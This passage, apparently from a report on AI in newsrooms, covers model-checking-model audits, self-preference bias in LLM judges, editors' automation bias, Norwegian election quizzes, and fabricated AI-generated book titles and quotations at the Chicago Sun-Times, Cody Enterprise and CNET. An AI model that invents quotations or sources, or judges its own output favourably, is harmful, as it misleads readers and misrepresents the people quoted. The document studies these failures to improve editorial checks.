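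Asking the same model again fixed few of its errors. The smaller Qwen model failed on 114 of the 300 claims. The researchers then had it read each packet five times, with the items in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. This fixed 17 of the failures, or 15%, but made 7 correct verdicts wrong. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that a chatbot usually gives a better answer if the user asks it to look at the evidence again. A chatbot with web access can find new pages on the second attempt, which these models could not do.

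Replacing the larger Qwen auditor with Gemma did not make the audit more independent. The biggest improvement came when the smaller, more decisive model audited the larger Qwen model, which often declined to decide. This fixed 37 of the larger model's 144 failures and spoiled 7 correct verdicts, but the combination still got only 186 claims right, the same number as the smaller model alone.

Agreement between models can give false reassurance. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined verdicts that Grok gave to users of the social network X. Perplexity confirmed 84% of the "true" verdicts it could resolve and 80% of the "false" ones. But in a study by Renault and colleagues, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers on only 57.9% of 188 posts. The two studies used different posts and categories, so errors shared by Grok and Perplexity can't explain the whole gap, though *Fact-check?* warns that such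 errors inflate its agreement figures.

A journalist at the Norwegian newspaper *Dagbladet* relied on this kind of agreement for an election quiz. He told Reisjå and Løvlie that he had compared answers from two AI systems and double-checked the facts where they differed. This method would miss any mistake that both systems made. He also did not know whether the colleagues who reviewed the quiz had used AI, so a model may have checked its own answers without anybody realising.

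The evidence that models favour their own writing is more mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine marked it down and three did neither. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human ratings and unrelated models for comparison and found that most judges overrated text from their own model family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent bias to judges that cannot tell which answer is right. After adjusting for this, it found that self-preference almost disappeared on a set of maths problems but remained for 7 of 11 models on a broad knowledge test. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found a general preference for model-written text but no detectable extra preference for a model's own.

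Buying the checking model from a different company might reduce self-preference where it exists, but many shared errors would remain. A newsroom would gain more from a check that works in a different way. A program that compares quotations word for word against the source will flag a false one, however plausible it sounds. The council's finance officer can say over the phone whether the pool lost money in 2021, even if nothing about it is online.

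### Pointing to the passage

A model is more useful to a fact-checker when it shows her the evidence instead of only a verdict. Suppose she uploads the council's accounts and asks about Marsh's claim that the pool has lost money every year since 2019. One tool answers only "false", while another highlights a line on page 14 that records a surplus of £12,000 in 2021. She opens the page and sees that the surplus belongs to the leisure centre's café. With the evidence, she can dismiss the false alarm in a minute, whereas the verdict alone might have led her to wrongly report that the claim was false.

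Pavlíček and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who saw none, and retrieved passages were the safer aid. They also note that professional fact-checkers want to know which evidence supports a verdict and what is missing from it.

The same approach works for checking a draft against its source, as long as the editor remembers that the tool also misses errors. Suppose an article has 40 claims, 6 of which conflict with the reporter's notes. The tool flags 8 claims, and 4 of them are real conflicts. The editor reads all 8 in about ten minutes and corrects the 4 errors. The other 2 errors are among the 32 claims the tool did not flag, and she will miss them if she assumes those claims are correct and doesn't check them herself.

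There may be no passage to find for Marsh's other claim, that the pool costs more to run than any other in the county. A model can list the county's pools and draft a request for each one's accounts, but the fact-checker has to send the requests and wait for the replies. If the article runs before they arrive, the newspaper can attribute the claim to Marsh and say it has not been able to confirm it.

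## Why editors miss errors in machine-written text

Human review includes comparing a draft with its notes, looking up passages that a fact-checking tool has flagged, and approving a summary. Almost all the newsroom AI guidelines in a 17-country analysis cited by Reisjå and Løvlie require people to supervise the technology. But a reviewer can read every word of a draft and still miss an error because she trusts the model too much or doesn't know the subject well enough to notice it.

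### Accepting what the model suggests

Automation bias can lead an editor to make a wrong change or to skip a check she should have made. She might change the pool survey's £1.4 million to £2.4 million because a checking tool recommends it, even though the survey is open on her desk. Or she might let through a sentence about where the school lessons will go because the tool did not flag it, when without the tool she would have rung the council.

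In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) watched journalism students accept a model's bad suggestions. For 14 weeks, five students turned local news articles into short TikTok videos in a newsroom the researchers had set up at a university. The students could use ReelFramer, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests characters for a role play and writes a script. One researcher acted as editor, reviewing every video, deciding whether to publish it, and judging whether each problem had come from the tool or the student.

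The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool. The editor found 34 problems and traced 26 of them to the tool. The students had spoken the lines on camera, so skimming can't explain why they missed the problems. When she asked why they had kept phrases such as "a comedy of wonders", they typically answered, "I guess it seemed OK."

Two professional television journalists made six more videos. Nine of the 14 problems in them came from the tool. One of the journalists performed a line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

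These numbers don't show that people overlook a model's mistakes more easily than their own. The tool accounted for 76% of the problems in the students' videos, but they had also used it for 77% of the videos. Nobody counted the problems that the students removed before filming, so the catch rate is unknown. Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity, and the editor's categories did not include false figures or invented quotations. The journalists were also new to this kind of video and may have assumed that the tool was better at the format than they were. Journalists checking text on a subject they know well, such as a court reporter reading about a trial, would probably miss fewer errors.

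Feedback seems to have helped. Each student had to reshoot their entire first video, but later ones often needed smaller changes or none, and both professionals' third videos needed no changes. People can apparently learn where a particular tool goes wrong if an editor points it out, but they may have to learn again when the newsroom changes its model.

Studies outside journalism have tested harder judgements. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which management consultants who used ChatGPT on difficult tasks were about 20% less likely to make the right recommendation. Its convincing but wrong analysis misled many of them. Reisjå and Løvlie cite studies that found people trusted AI advice too much in medicine, finance and military decisions. The size of the effect could be quite different in a newsroom, because the consultants were using a model to solve a problem, whereas an editor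 reviews a finished text and may have the reporter's notes to hand.

### When errors become rare

An editor who finds a mistake in every second draft keeps looking for them, but after 50 clean drafts she expects the next one to be clean too. Psychologists have studied this problem in people who watch radar screens or search luggage scans. They tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Their error rates can't be applied to newsrooms, because reading an article is a different task. But tiredness doesn't fully explain the misses, and the rest of the explanation probably applies to editors as well.

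Suppose a sentence in the pool article contains a suspiciously round number, and that such numbers are five times as common in wrong sentences as in correct ones. Then:

odds that the sentence is wrong = odds before she noticed the number × 5

Suppose an editor sees an odd number in a story about a council, and such numbers are five times as likely to appear in a wrong sentence as in a correct one. If one in 10 of the model's sentences is wrong, the odds of an error rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a 36% chance, and she calls the council to check. If one in 200 is wrong, the odds rise from 1:199 to 5:199, about a 2.5% chance, and she probably reads on. An editor who sensibly trusts a better model more will therefore miss some errors that she would have caught in a worse model's drafts.

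In an extreme case, a better model could lead to more published errors. Suppose an old model makes 10 errors in every 100 articles and editors catch 80% of them, so two reach readers. A new model makes four, but the editors have come to trust it and catch only 40%, so 2.4 reach readers.

A newsroom could plant known errors in some drafts, as it would to test a checking tool, and count how many its editors find. This would measure the share of errors they catch, which testing the model does not. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into luggage scans. If editors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 39% and 78%, a wide range that would still rule out any claim that review catches nearly everything. The planted errors should resemble a model's real ones, such as "would cost" in place of "could be up to", since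 an editor may be much better at spotting misspelt names. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure they are removed before each draft is published.

### The ironies of automation

A reviewer who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error will not catch it by paying more attention. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial systems by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how automation can cause this problem. A machine takes over the routine work, and a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. As Reisjå and Løvlie summarise the argument, people lose skills they do not use regularly. That person is therefore out of practice when they have to step in, and the job may be harder than the routine work was.

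A reporter who has read council accounts for years may know that the leisure centre's café has its own budget, so she will doubt a machine-written sentence reporting that the pool made a surplus. A colleague who has only ever asked a model about the accounts has less reason to doubt the sentence, and could approve it even after reading it with full attention.

### Four Norwegian newsrooms and their election quizzes

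Reisjå and Løvlie looked for these problems in Norway's four largest news organisations by digital readership, the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the tabloids VG and Dagbladet. Between January and November 2025, they held 13 interviews, two with each organisation's AI manager, before and after the parliamentary election of 8 September, and one with each of five journalists. They chose an election because newsrooms should be especially careful during one, so if a model's errors get through then, they probably also get through in an ordinary week.

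All four newsrooms had trained their staff and required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication. The managers trusted journalists to be critical of what the tools produced, and also wanted them to use the tools more. VG told its journalists to put new ideas to an AI service before discussing them with a colleague. During the campaign, a record 60% of them used AI at the same time, against a target of 80%.

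Plans for public chatbots and live fact-checking produced little, but journalists used models to help make the party quizzes. These ask voters for their views on political issues and show which parties agree with them most. Readers completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times, VG's 2.2 million times and TV2's 918,000 times, in an election with 3.2 million votes. Many people may have taken more than one quiz, but a slanted question could still reach a large share of the electorate.

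| Newsroom | Who made the quiz | What the models did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV2 | A student intern | Searched the party programmes and wrote summaries, which she rephrased | Four or five errors, and a slanted phrase that a colleague caught |
| NRK | An experienced quiz maker | Searched the programmes and translated his text | He found errors, some of them serious, and did most of the work himself |
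| Dagbladet | A journalist new to the quiz | Suggested missing topics, summarised the programmes and placed parties on a scale | He did not know how the models had affected the result |
| VG | A journalist new to the quiz | Suggested questions and simplified the language | At least one question kept the model's wording |

TV2 gave the job to the intern because its experienced political journalists had other work. She had political experience from outside journalism, and TV2 trained her to assess the models' output critically. One of her tools was NotebookLM, which she liked because it gave clear references to the party programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong to her, but not always when it looked right. The quiz had four or five errors that she blamed on her own checking or on a problem of definition. She told Reisjå and Løvlie that she would rather have done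 the work by hand but did not have time.

Her method can find only errors that look wrong to the person checking. An intern with references to every party programme could have opened each one, but that would have taken up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

A model generated a quiz question containing the slanted phrase "working capital". The intern who sent the quiz round for comments did not know that opponents of Norway's wealth tax use the phrase as an argument, but an economics journalist recognised it, and the intern took it out. Comparing the question with the party programmes might not have exposed the problem, since a party that opposes the tax might use the same phrase.

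The quiz maker at NRK had planned to rely on AI much more. NRK expected AI to save time, so it added more parties and questions than in earlier years. But he found that correcting the model's suggestions took longer than doing the tasks himself, which left him with "an insane amount of work".

The most experienced quiz maker used AI the least, perhaps because he saw errors that a beginner would have accepted. But he also had a different tool and a larger quiz, and he already knew how to do the job by hand. Nobody counted the errors in all four quizzes, so it is unknown whether NRK's was the most accurate.

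### Catch-22 or controlled change

Reisjå and Løvlie call the newsrooms' position a "Catch-22". Newsrooms need expert staff to find a model's errors, but heavy use of the model takes away work that builds and maintains their expertise. As a result, fewer people will be able to find the errors over time.

The interviews support the first part of this argument well. The economics journalist caught the phrase because they knew the subject. Reisjå and Løvlie note that the catch also depended on the journalist having time to read the quiz, the intern trusting the journalist's judgement, and TV2 still employing someone with that knowledge.

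The loss of skill is still a prediction, because nobody tested the journalists' knowledge at the start and end of the ten months. Ten months would also be a short time for an expert to forget much. The intern may have learned a good deal about party politics from making the quiz. But three of the four newsrooms gave the job to people with little experience of political journalism, and Reisjå and Løvlie think some of them might not have been given it without AI.

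*On Controlled Change* (Dodds, Yeung et al., 2025), based on interviews with 13 journalists, editors and managers in Dutch newsrooms, reached a more optimistic conclusion: journalists were bringing in AI under supervision and on their own terms. They wrote guidelines they expected to revise, tested tools to see whether they needed them, and discussed what the tools did badly. In one newsroom, staff sent the IT department a list of tasks they wanted AI to do and wrote prompts together in small groups. A technology journalist objected to having a model summarise a 30-page report because critical reading was what he was paid for.

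Both studies could be right. The Norwegian newsrooms also had guidelines, training and experiments, and they dropped several public services that did not work well enough. Launching a chatbot is a single, visible decision that managers can control. They have much less control over whether an intern working alone opens a party programme to check an answer that looks fine, a decision she may make hundreds of times. The Dutch interviews contain a similar contrast between the technology journalist, who wanted to keep reading documents himself, and another journalist, who described giving a model some links to get a quick recap of the night's events in Ukraine.

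The Dutch interviews are also older, held by Dodds and colleagues between May and August 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, when newsrooms were still deciding what to allow. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average, and the researchers did not compare what people said with what their newsrooms published. Reisjå and Løvlie could at least compare the managers' plans with their accounts after the election.

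In *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), a study of local journalism, six participants worried that they would lose their autonomy to automation or be unable to verify what AI tools produced.

Interviews with nine people can show how an error gets past review, but not how often it happens. The intern's count of four or five errors is self-reported, and the other journalists may have forgotten errors, never noticed them or preferred not to mention them. Reisjå was on study leave from NRK at the time and had previously worked for VG. This helped her reach people and understand their work, but it may also have affected what they told her and how she interpreted it. Løvlie, who had no connection with any of them, acted as an outside critic.

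### The reading list in the Chicago Sun-Times

Sometimes a newsroom misses errors because none of its editors reads the text. On 18 May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* included a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". One page recommended 15 books by real authors, but Axios reports in *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025) that the first ten books do not exist. The book at the top of the list, *Tidewater Dreams*, was supposedly a climate novel by Isabel Allende. Telander reports in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* that the guide also contained fake experts and quotations.

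The guide had passed through several hands:

1. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, used AI for research and did not check what it gave him. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he said in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*.
2. King Features, a company that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers, supplied the guide. It had a strict policy against using AI to create content, but Buscaglia had not told it that he used AI. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, could not establish who at the company was responsible for editing his work.
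3. The circulation department of the *Sun-Times* bought the guide to save money. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* reports that the department trusted King Features to meet the newspaper's editorial standards.
4. Melissa Bell, chief executive of the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, quickly approved the deal, which she later counted among five human mistakes behind the affair.
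5. The newspaper printed the guide without showing it to its editors. A spokesman explained in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times Was Made by Magazine* that the owner had not reviewed King Features inserts in the past, because it wrongly assumed that the supplier had an editorial process.

*The Philadelphia Inquirer* had published the same guide three days earlier. Its name was on the cover, but its news staff did not help edit or produce the guide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The *Chicago Sun-Times* newsroom had not reviewed the guide either, and readers could not tell. In a statement quoted in Techdirt's *Whoops*, the *Sun-Times* admitted that it had not acknowledged the outside supplier.

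WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* notes that a fifth of the newspaper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier. The cuts may have made bought-in material more attractive, but they don't explain why the newspaper didn't review the insert, because it hadn't reviewed these inserts before the buyouts either.

At least 10 of the 15 books were fake, so an editor who searched for three titles at random would have had about a 98% chance of finding a fake within a few minutes (the chance of picking three real ones was at most 5/15 × 4/14 × 3/13, or about 2%). If only one of the 15 had been fake, the same search would have found it just 20% of the time. A quick sample can expose a page that nobody has checked, but it is a poor way to find a single error in careful work.

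The *Sun-Times* now has a standards team review licensed content with newsroom editors, and requires a clear statement of where the content comes from.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer catches an error only if she looks at it closely, suspects that it is wrong, can confirm this and can get it corrected before publication. The share of errors that she catches is therefore:

r = t × k × s × p

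- t is the share of errors in the passages that she has time to examine.
- k is the share of those that she knows enough to question.
- s is the share of the questioned errors that she can confirm with a source.
- p is the share of the confirmed errors that she can stop from being published.

If each is 80%, she catches only 41% of the errors, and if any one is zero, she catches none. In Chicago, t was zero because no editor in the newsroom looked at the guide, so training the editors to spot hallucinations would have made no difference.

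Newsrooms often use models to save time. At Quartz's rate of 52 stories a day, a reporter has about nine minutes to write and check each one. Dagbladet has a tool that turns another outlet's article into a draft within seconds. The paper's AI manager said some people had published three such stories in an evening while also doing more important journalism. An editor planning the day's output should set aside time for checking first, then decide how many stories fit.

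Nobody knows every subject, so a newsroom has to match the text to the reviewer. TV2's intern did this by sending her quiz round for comments. A newsroom could do it deliberately by listing who knows about tax, health or local planning and asking them to read only the parts on their subject. To keep its staff's knowledge up to date, it could have reporters do some tasks without a model. An intern might read two of the party programmes in full and answer the quiz for those parties herself. Comparing her answers with the model's would also show how often the model was wrong.

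An editor who has the draft but not the source material can judge only whether the draft sounds right. She needs the sources, such as transcripts, surveys and press releases, with each claim linked to the passage it relies on. She should then check every name, figure, quotation and stated cause, including those that look fine. She still won't notice a document that the model never found, so the reporter should also give her a list of the places searched.

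Editors can use their checking time better if they know where a model was used. Suppose an article has 40 sentences and five errors, and four of the errors are among the 10 sentences that a model wrote. If an editor has time to check only 10 sentences and picks them at random, they will contain 1.25 errors on average. If she knows which sentences the model wrote and checks those, they will contain four. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping track of AI-generated material for this reason. She could still miss the fifth error, so the other sentences should be checked too. Marking also becomes harder when a model has helped with the research, the outline and the wording, and two of the Norwegian newspapers dropped or loosened their labels for readers partly because AI was involved in so many steps. A short note to the editor, such as "model summarised the survey, I wrote the rest", could still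 be practical.

Finally, somebody has to be able to stop publication. Bloomberg staff said they could not prevent the newsroom's summary tool from publishing errors, so even a reader who caught every error could only have corrected it afterwards. A reviewer may also have the formal authority to delay an alert but know that her manager will be angry if she does. Newsrooms can make the safe choice easier by automatically holding an article until someone approves it, even if the deadline passes.

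### Who takes the blame

Many newsrooms hold the editor who approved an article responsible for its errors. This is fair if the editor could have caught them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the editor could not. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a person with little control over what happened may take the blame and protect the organisation that built or chose the system.

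Yu and colleagues see this risk among front-line journalists. A reporter at a state-affiliated Chinese outlet told them, "With my pay and resources I can only verify so far." The reporter's manager had suggested asking AI for a dozen questions if the reporter couldn't think of any. A journalist at a German public broadcaster described a colleague who had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. The journalist felt sorry for the colleague, who had been busy and stressed, but still thought journalists must take responsibility for their stories.

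Another interviewee at a German public broadcaster held management responsible unless employees were negligent or ignored the approval procedure. She argued that no organisation could employ 15,000 people to check AI-generated texts. But she was the editor who sometimes used her own AI assistant instead of the approved tool. She could be blamed if that workaround produced an error, even though her employer's choice of tools had contributed to it.

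Buscaglia only partly fits the idea, because he chose to use AI and could have searched for the titles himself. He accepted full responsibility, and King Features fired him. But he had no control over whether anyone at King Features or the two newspapers read his work, and firing him did not fix that. Bell's list of mistakes, which included her own approval of the deal, was more useful because it led the newspaper to change how it handles licensed content. TV2's intern also blamed herself, though others had assigned the quiz to a beginner and given her too little time to do it by hand.

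A newsroom can judge such cases more fairly if reviewers briefly record what they checked, which sources they had and how long they spent. If the record for the pool article reads "four minutes, no survey", an editor who later finds a wrong repair figure should first ask who sent the article for approval without the survey.

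## Correcting errors after publication

The pool article goes online with the sentence "Repairs will cost £2.4 million." The next morning, the council's surveyor calls to say that his report put the cost at £1.4 million. The newsroom now has to deal with an error that every earlier check missed, and it usually does so in four steps:

1. Someone passes the complaint to an editor, unless the newsroom has discovered the error itself.
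2. The editor compares the sentence with the survey and the reporter's notes, and finds out where the wrong figure came from.
3. She decides between a correction, an editor's note and a retraction.
4. She tells readers what was wrong and alerts any outlet that copied the story.

A correction replaces a wrong fact in a story that is otherwise sound. An editor's note explains a problem that new wording can't fix, as when the *Financial Times* kept Ricardo Hausmann's column online with a note about his use of AI. A retraction withdraws a story that readers can't rely on, such as *Ars Technica*'s article with the invented Shambaugh quotations. The pool article needs only a correction, unless the editor finds that the interview with Marsh never took place.

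### How few errors newspapers corrected

The Society of Professional Journalists tells its members to "admit mistakes and correct them promptly", a rule quoted in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*. Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, measured how often American newspapers did this before generative AI. According to a 2007 Slate article, researchers collected 3,600 locally written stories from ten daily newspapers and asked a main source in each to list any factual errors. About 69% replied, reporting 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, roughly half of the stories they checked. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those 1,220 stories, or 1.9%.

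Only 130 sources said they had asked for a correction, and they got four. If the newspapers had granted every request, they would still have corrected only about 12% of the flawed stories. In an earlier Maier study of the Raleigh *News & Observer*, discussed in WNYC Studios' *Newspaper Errors*, 262 sources found mistakes and just 1% of them contacted the newspaper.

Journalists were more optimistic about corrections. *Scott Maier* (2009), a short piece Maier wrote for Nieman Lab, cites surveys in which most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error. In 2009, the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few of them from 2004.

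Maier took the sources' word for what was wrong, but reporters often disagree with their sources about what counts as an error, according to research reviewed in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012). Most of the errors were minor, such as an incorrect age or job title, so newspapers may have corrected serious errors more often than 1.9% of the time.

Their own study repeated the survey in Europe in 2008. Sources found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories, compared with 48% in a larger American sample. The Italian figure was 52%, but only 15% of the sources there replied. Misquotation, one of the most common complaints, affected 21% of the American stories and 27% of the Swiss ones, so it was a problem long before chatbots. The study did not measure how many errors the newspapers corrected, so it can't confirm the 1.9% figure. Porlezza was not aware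 of any recent studies, according to Swissinfo's *How a media industry under pressure does verification*.

Porlezza and colleagues point out that journalists have little incentive to correct themselves. A reporter or newspaper that admits every mistake can look less careful than one that admits none. The *New York Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, an increase Slate attributes to the paper inviting complaints by email and telephone. A newsroom that starts looking for AI errors will probably publish more corrections, even if its articles are improving.

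### Who notices the errors

In July 2024, CJ Baker, a reporter at the *Powell Tribune* in Wyoming, took an interest in a scoop by a rival newspaper, the *Cody Enterprise*. Its new reporter, Aaron Pelczar, had quoted a game warden and a prosecutor on the sentencing of a hunter who had poached two elk. The quotations sounded like a press release, but the authorities had not issued one. Baker then asked people quoted in Pelczar's other stories whether they had said the words attributed to them, as he recounts in *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns*.

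Seven people told the *Tribune* that they had not given Pelczar the quotes he attributed to them. They included Wyoming's governor, Mark Gordon, and a professor of extragalactic astronomy in Manchester, England, whom Pelczar had quoted as a meteorologist on the clear skies forecast for Cody. Pelczar first claimed that some of the quotes came from court papers, but later admitted that he couldn't find them there and that an AI tool might have made them up. He resigned in early August, about two months after his first article. His editors had also missed a more obvious sign of AI use in a story about a parade, which ended by explaining that "this structure" put the most critical information first.

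Most of the false quotations were innocuous, which gave the people misquoted little reason to complain. The owner of a liquor store told Baker he "very well could have said" the words attributed to him. Gordon's staff learned of two fake quotations only when Baker called them, according to *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson, 2024).

Baker read the *Enterprise* regularly because it was a competitor, and he knew whom to call. A town with one newspaper has no such rival. Other people who find errors each tend to notice a different kind:

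- **Readers** recognise text they have seen before. In 2026, one told the *New York Times* that a book review resembled an earlier review in the *Guardian*. Tobitt reports that the freelance reviewer had used an AI tool that added the *Guardian*'s material to his draft.
- **Accounts staff** see names and payment details, which exposed Margaux Blanchard and Joseph Wales. This does not help with a staff reporter who has a real bank account.
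- **People with stolen identities** recognise their own names. *Science* magazine published an article by someone posing as the British journalist Caroline Williams and, as Tobitt describes, discovered the fraud three months later from the real Williams's warnings online.
- **AI companies** can see accounts that newsrooms can't. OpenAI traced almost 100 articles under seven false bylines to an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT.

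Readers also notice leftover chatbot text. In July 2026, some pointed out that a Facebook post by the British news site Bristol Live ended with an offer to write more headlines. Such text shows that someone used a model carelessly, but the facts in the post may still be right, and a more careful user would have deleted the leftover text.

A newsroom can make Maier's survey a routine check rather than rely on luck. Each week, an editor might choose two of a reporter's stories at random and email a person quoted in each to ask whether they said those words, which would take her a few minutes. If 10% of the stories contain an invented quotation from the person she contacts, and 69% of people reply, as in Maier's study, she has about a 68% chance of finding at least one fake within eight weeks.

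### When one error points to others

A reporter who takes quotations from a chatbot without checking them is likely to do it again, whereas one who mishears a figure may never repeat the mistake. A faulty prompt can also introduce errors into every article that an editor runs through it. The editor of the pool article therefore needs to know which other articles went through the same tool, came from the same reporter or were checked by the same reviewer.

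CNET, an American technology site, carried out an early audit of this kind in January 2023. Its finance team had published 77 short explainers drafted by an in-house AI tool, and editors had reviewed all of them. One, about compound interest, implied that $10,000 saved at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year. The correct figure is $300 ($10,000 × 0.03), as B&T's *CNET Publishes AI-Written Articles, Errors, Corrections Ensue* explains. CNET published a 163-word correction, according to Vice's *CNET Defends Use of AI Blogger After Embarrassing 163-Word Correction*, and warned readers of its other AI-assisted stories that it was checking those stories too.

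CNET (2023) later confirmed the total of 77 stories but did not say how many it had corrected. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* puts the number at 41. *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023) summarises a report by The Verge that gives the same figure. CNET described a small number of the corrections as substantial. Others fixed transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language. In a handful of stories, an editor had misused the plagiarism checker or the checker had missed copied sentences.

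The 41 corrected stories make up 53% of the total, close to the share of stories in which Maier's sources found errors. The similar shares don't show that AI drafts and human articles were equally accurate, because CNET also counted vague wording, while Maier's sources reported only factual errors. The bigger difference is that CNET looked for errors and corrected dozens of stories within weeks, while the newspapers in Maier's study mostly left their errors uncorrected. But the team that edited CNET's drafts also audited them, so it may have missed some errors twice.

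Later reviews have varied widely in scope.

| Review | What prompted it | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cody Enterprise*, 2024 | Baker's findings | All of Pelczar's stories | Fake quotations in seven stories by mid-August, with the review unfinished |
| Business Insider, 2025 | Questions about Blanchard | The site's wider output | 38 personal essays removed, no problems in news articles |
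| Ars Technica, 2026 | Shambaugh's complaint | "Recent work" | No further problems |
| Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter, 2026 | A freelancer's suspicion about one post | 53 posts | Fake quotations in 15 |
| *New York Times* book reviewer, 2026 | A reader's message | His earlier reviews for the newspaper | No further problems |

*Wyoming reporter uncovers competitor using AI-generated quotes* (Mahadevan, 2024) reported that the *Enterprise* had corrected four articles by 9 August. A few days later, its editor told Hanson that he had found seven. Stopping at the first four would have left at least three uncorrected. *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (DutchNews, 2026) reported that the 53 posts by Vandermeersch date from October 2025 onwards, so that count can't show whether his earlier writing has the same problem.

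Ars Technica published its note two days after the article. The note's phrase "recent work" could mean five articles or fifty, and finding no errors is stronger evidence if more articles were checked. Suppose a reporter has written 60 stories, six of which contain a fake quotation. An editor who reads 10 at random has about a 32% chance of missing all six, while one who reads 30 has about a 1% chance. If the reporter is known to have used a faulty method, checking every quotation is safer still.

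A freelancer's other clients need to hear about the problem too. The Australian site Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, who had broken the site's rules by using ChatGPT to proofread and suggest phrasing. Tobitt reports that the *Saturday Paper* also added a note to an article she had written for it.

### Why trackers cannot give an error rate

Several organisations collect cases like these. Tobitt keeps a list of the "main cases" for Press Gazette and asks readers to send in any that are missing. The AI Incident Database builds its entries from published reports, and its entry on the Ars Technica article, *Incident 1392* (2026), draws on five of them. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news coverage automatically.

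All three depend on somebody discovering an error and somebody else writing about it:

cases in a tracker = articles × error rate × share discovered × share reported

With invented numbers, a famous newspaper can look worse than a group of local ones that make far more mistakes:

| | Famous newspaper | Local newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Articles written with a model | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with a serious error | 1% | 3% |
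| Share of errors discovered | 10% | 1% |
| Share of discovered errors reported | 50% | 10% |
| Cases in the tracker | 5 | 3 |

The local newspapers have 3,000 flawed articles and the famous one has 100. Real trackers probably have a similar bias. Russell and colleagues found much heavier AI use at small American newspapers than at large ones, yet many entries in Press Gazette's list concern well-known papers such as the *New York Times* and the *Telegraph*.

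The entries also differ in scale and kind. The Ars Technica case involves one article, and the Iranian operation almost 100. The *Financial Times* entry concerns a broken rule on AI rather than a false statement, and when *Science* removed the article by the false Williams, it had found no specific errors in it. Dates can mislead too. The entry *CNET Lays Off Staff After AI-Generated Articles Cause Errors and Plagiarism Scandal* (2023) in the OECD's monitor is dated March, although CNET made its corrections in January. A monthly count of such entries would therefore partly measure news coverage. A rise could mean that models are making more errors, that more journalists are using models, or that more people are looking for errors.

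Trackers of published AI errors are much more useful for learning how errors happen than for estimating how often they do. An editor who reads Press Gazette's list will learn to phone new contributors and search copy for leftover prompts. To estimate her newsroom's error rate, she would have to check a random sample of its articles.

### What a correction should say

Readers need to know what was false. When a model was involved, they also need to know what it did, which check failed and what else the newsroom has reviewed, because other articles may have the same fault. Published corrections have rarely included this much detail. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* describes an analysis by Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University, in which only 30% of corrections specified when the error happened, very few explained how it happened, and virtually none described how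 the newspaper would prevent another.

Three notes about AI errors do somewhat better, though unevenly. The first column below uses the sentences Baker quotes from the *Enterprise*'s printed correction, the second uses Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), and the third uses the note Tobitt reprints about the *New York Times* book review.

| | *Cody Enterprise* | Ars Technica | *New York Times* |
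|---|---|---|---|
| What was wrong | Quotations in "several" articles | Quotations attributed to one source | Material from the *Guardian* without credit |
| What the tool did | Misquoted people | Generated the quotations | Put the *Guardian*'s material into a draft |
| Which check failed | "Oversight" | The writers broke the site's AI policy | The reviewer did not find and remove the material |
| What else the newsroom reviewed | No mention | Recent work | The reviewer's earlier work for the newspaper |

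The *New York Times* note is the most useful because it explains how the material got in and limits the review to a clear set of articles, but it doesn't explain why the newspaper's editors missed the overlap. The *Enterprise* wrote that "Artificial Intelligence was allowed to misquote individuals", which obscures who allowed it. CJR made a similar complaint about Vandermeersch's apology, arguing that there is "little accountability in blaming a chatbot".

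For the pool article, all four points fit into a short note:

> Correction, 2 October: This article originally said that repairs to the pool would cost £2.4 million. That was an estimate by the council leader, Ann Marsh. The council's survey puts the cost at £1.4 million. An AI tool removed Marsh's name while shortening the article, and our editor approved the shortened version without seeing the survey. We have checked the 31 other articles that the tool shortened in September and corrected two.

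Newsrooms also need to explain why they remove an article. When several outlets withdrew work by Victoria Goldiee, the *Guardian* cited "editorial standards reasons", which could mean anything from plagiarism to a legal threat. The *Journal of the Law Society of Scotland* told readers that the quotations in her article were probably fabricated, so they would know not to repeat them, and its editor apologised to the people quoted.

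### Copies, archives and AI answers

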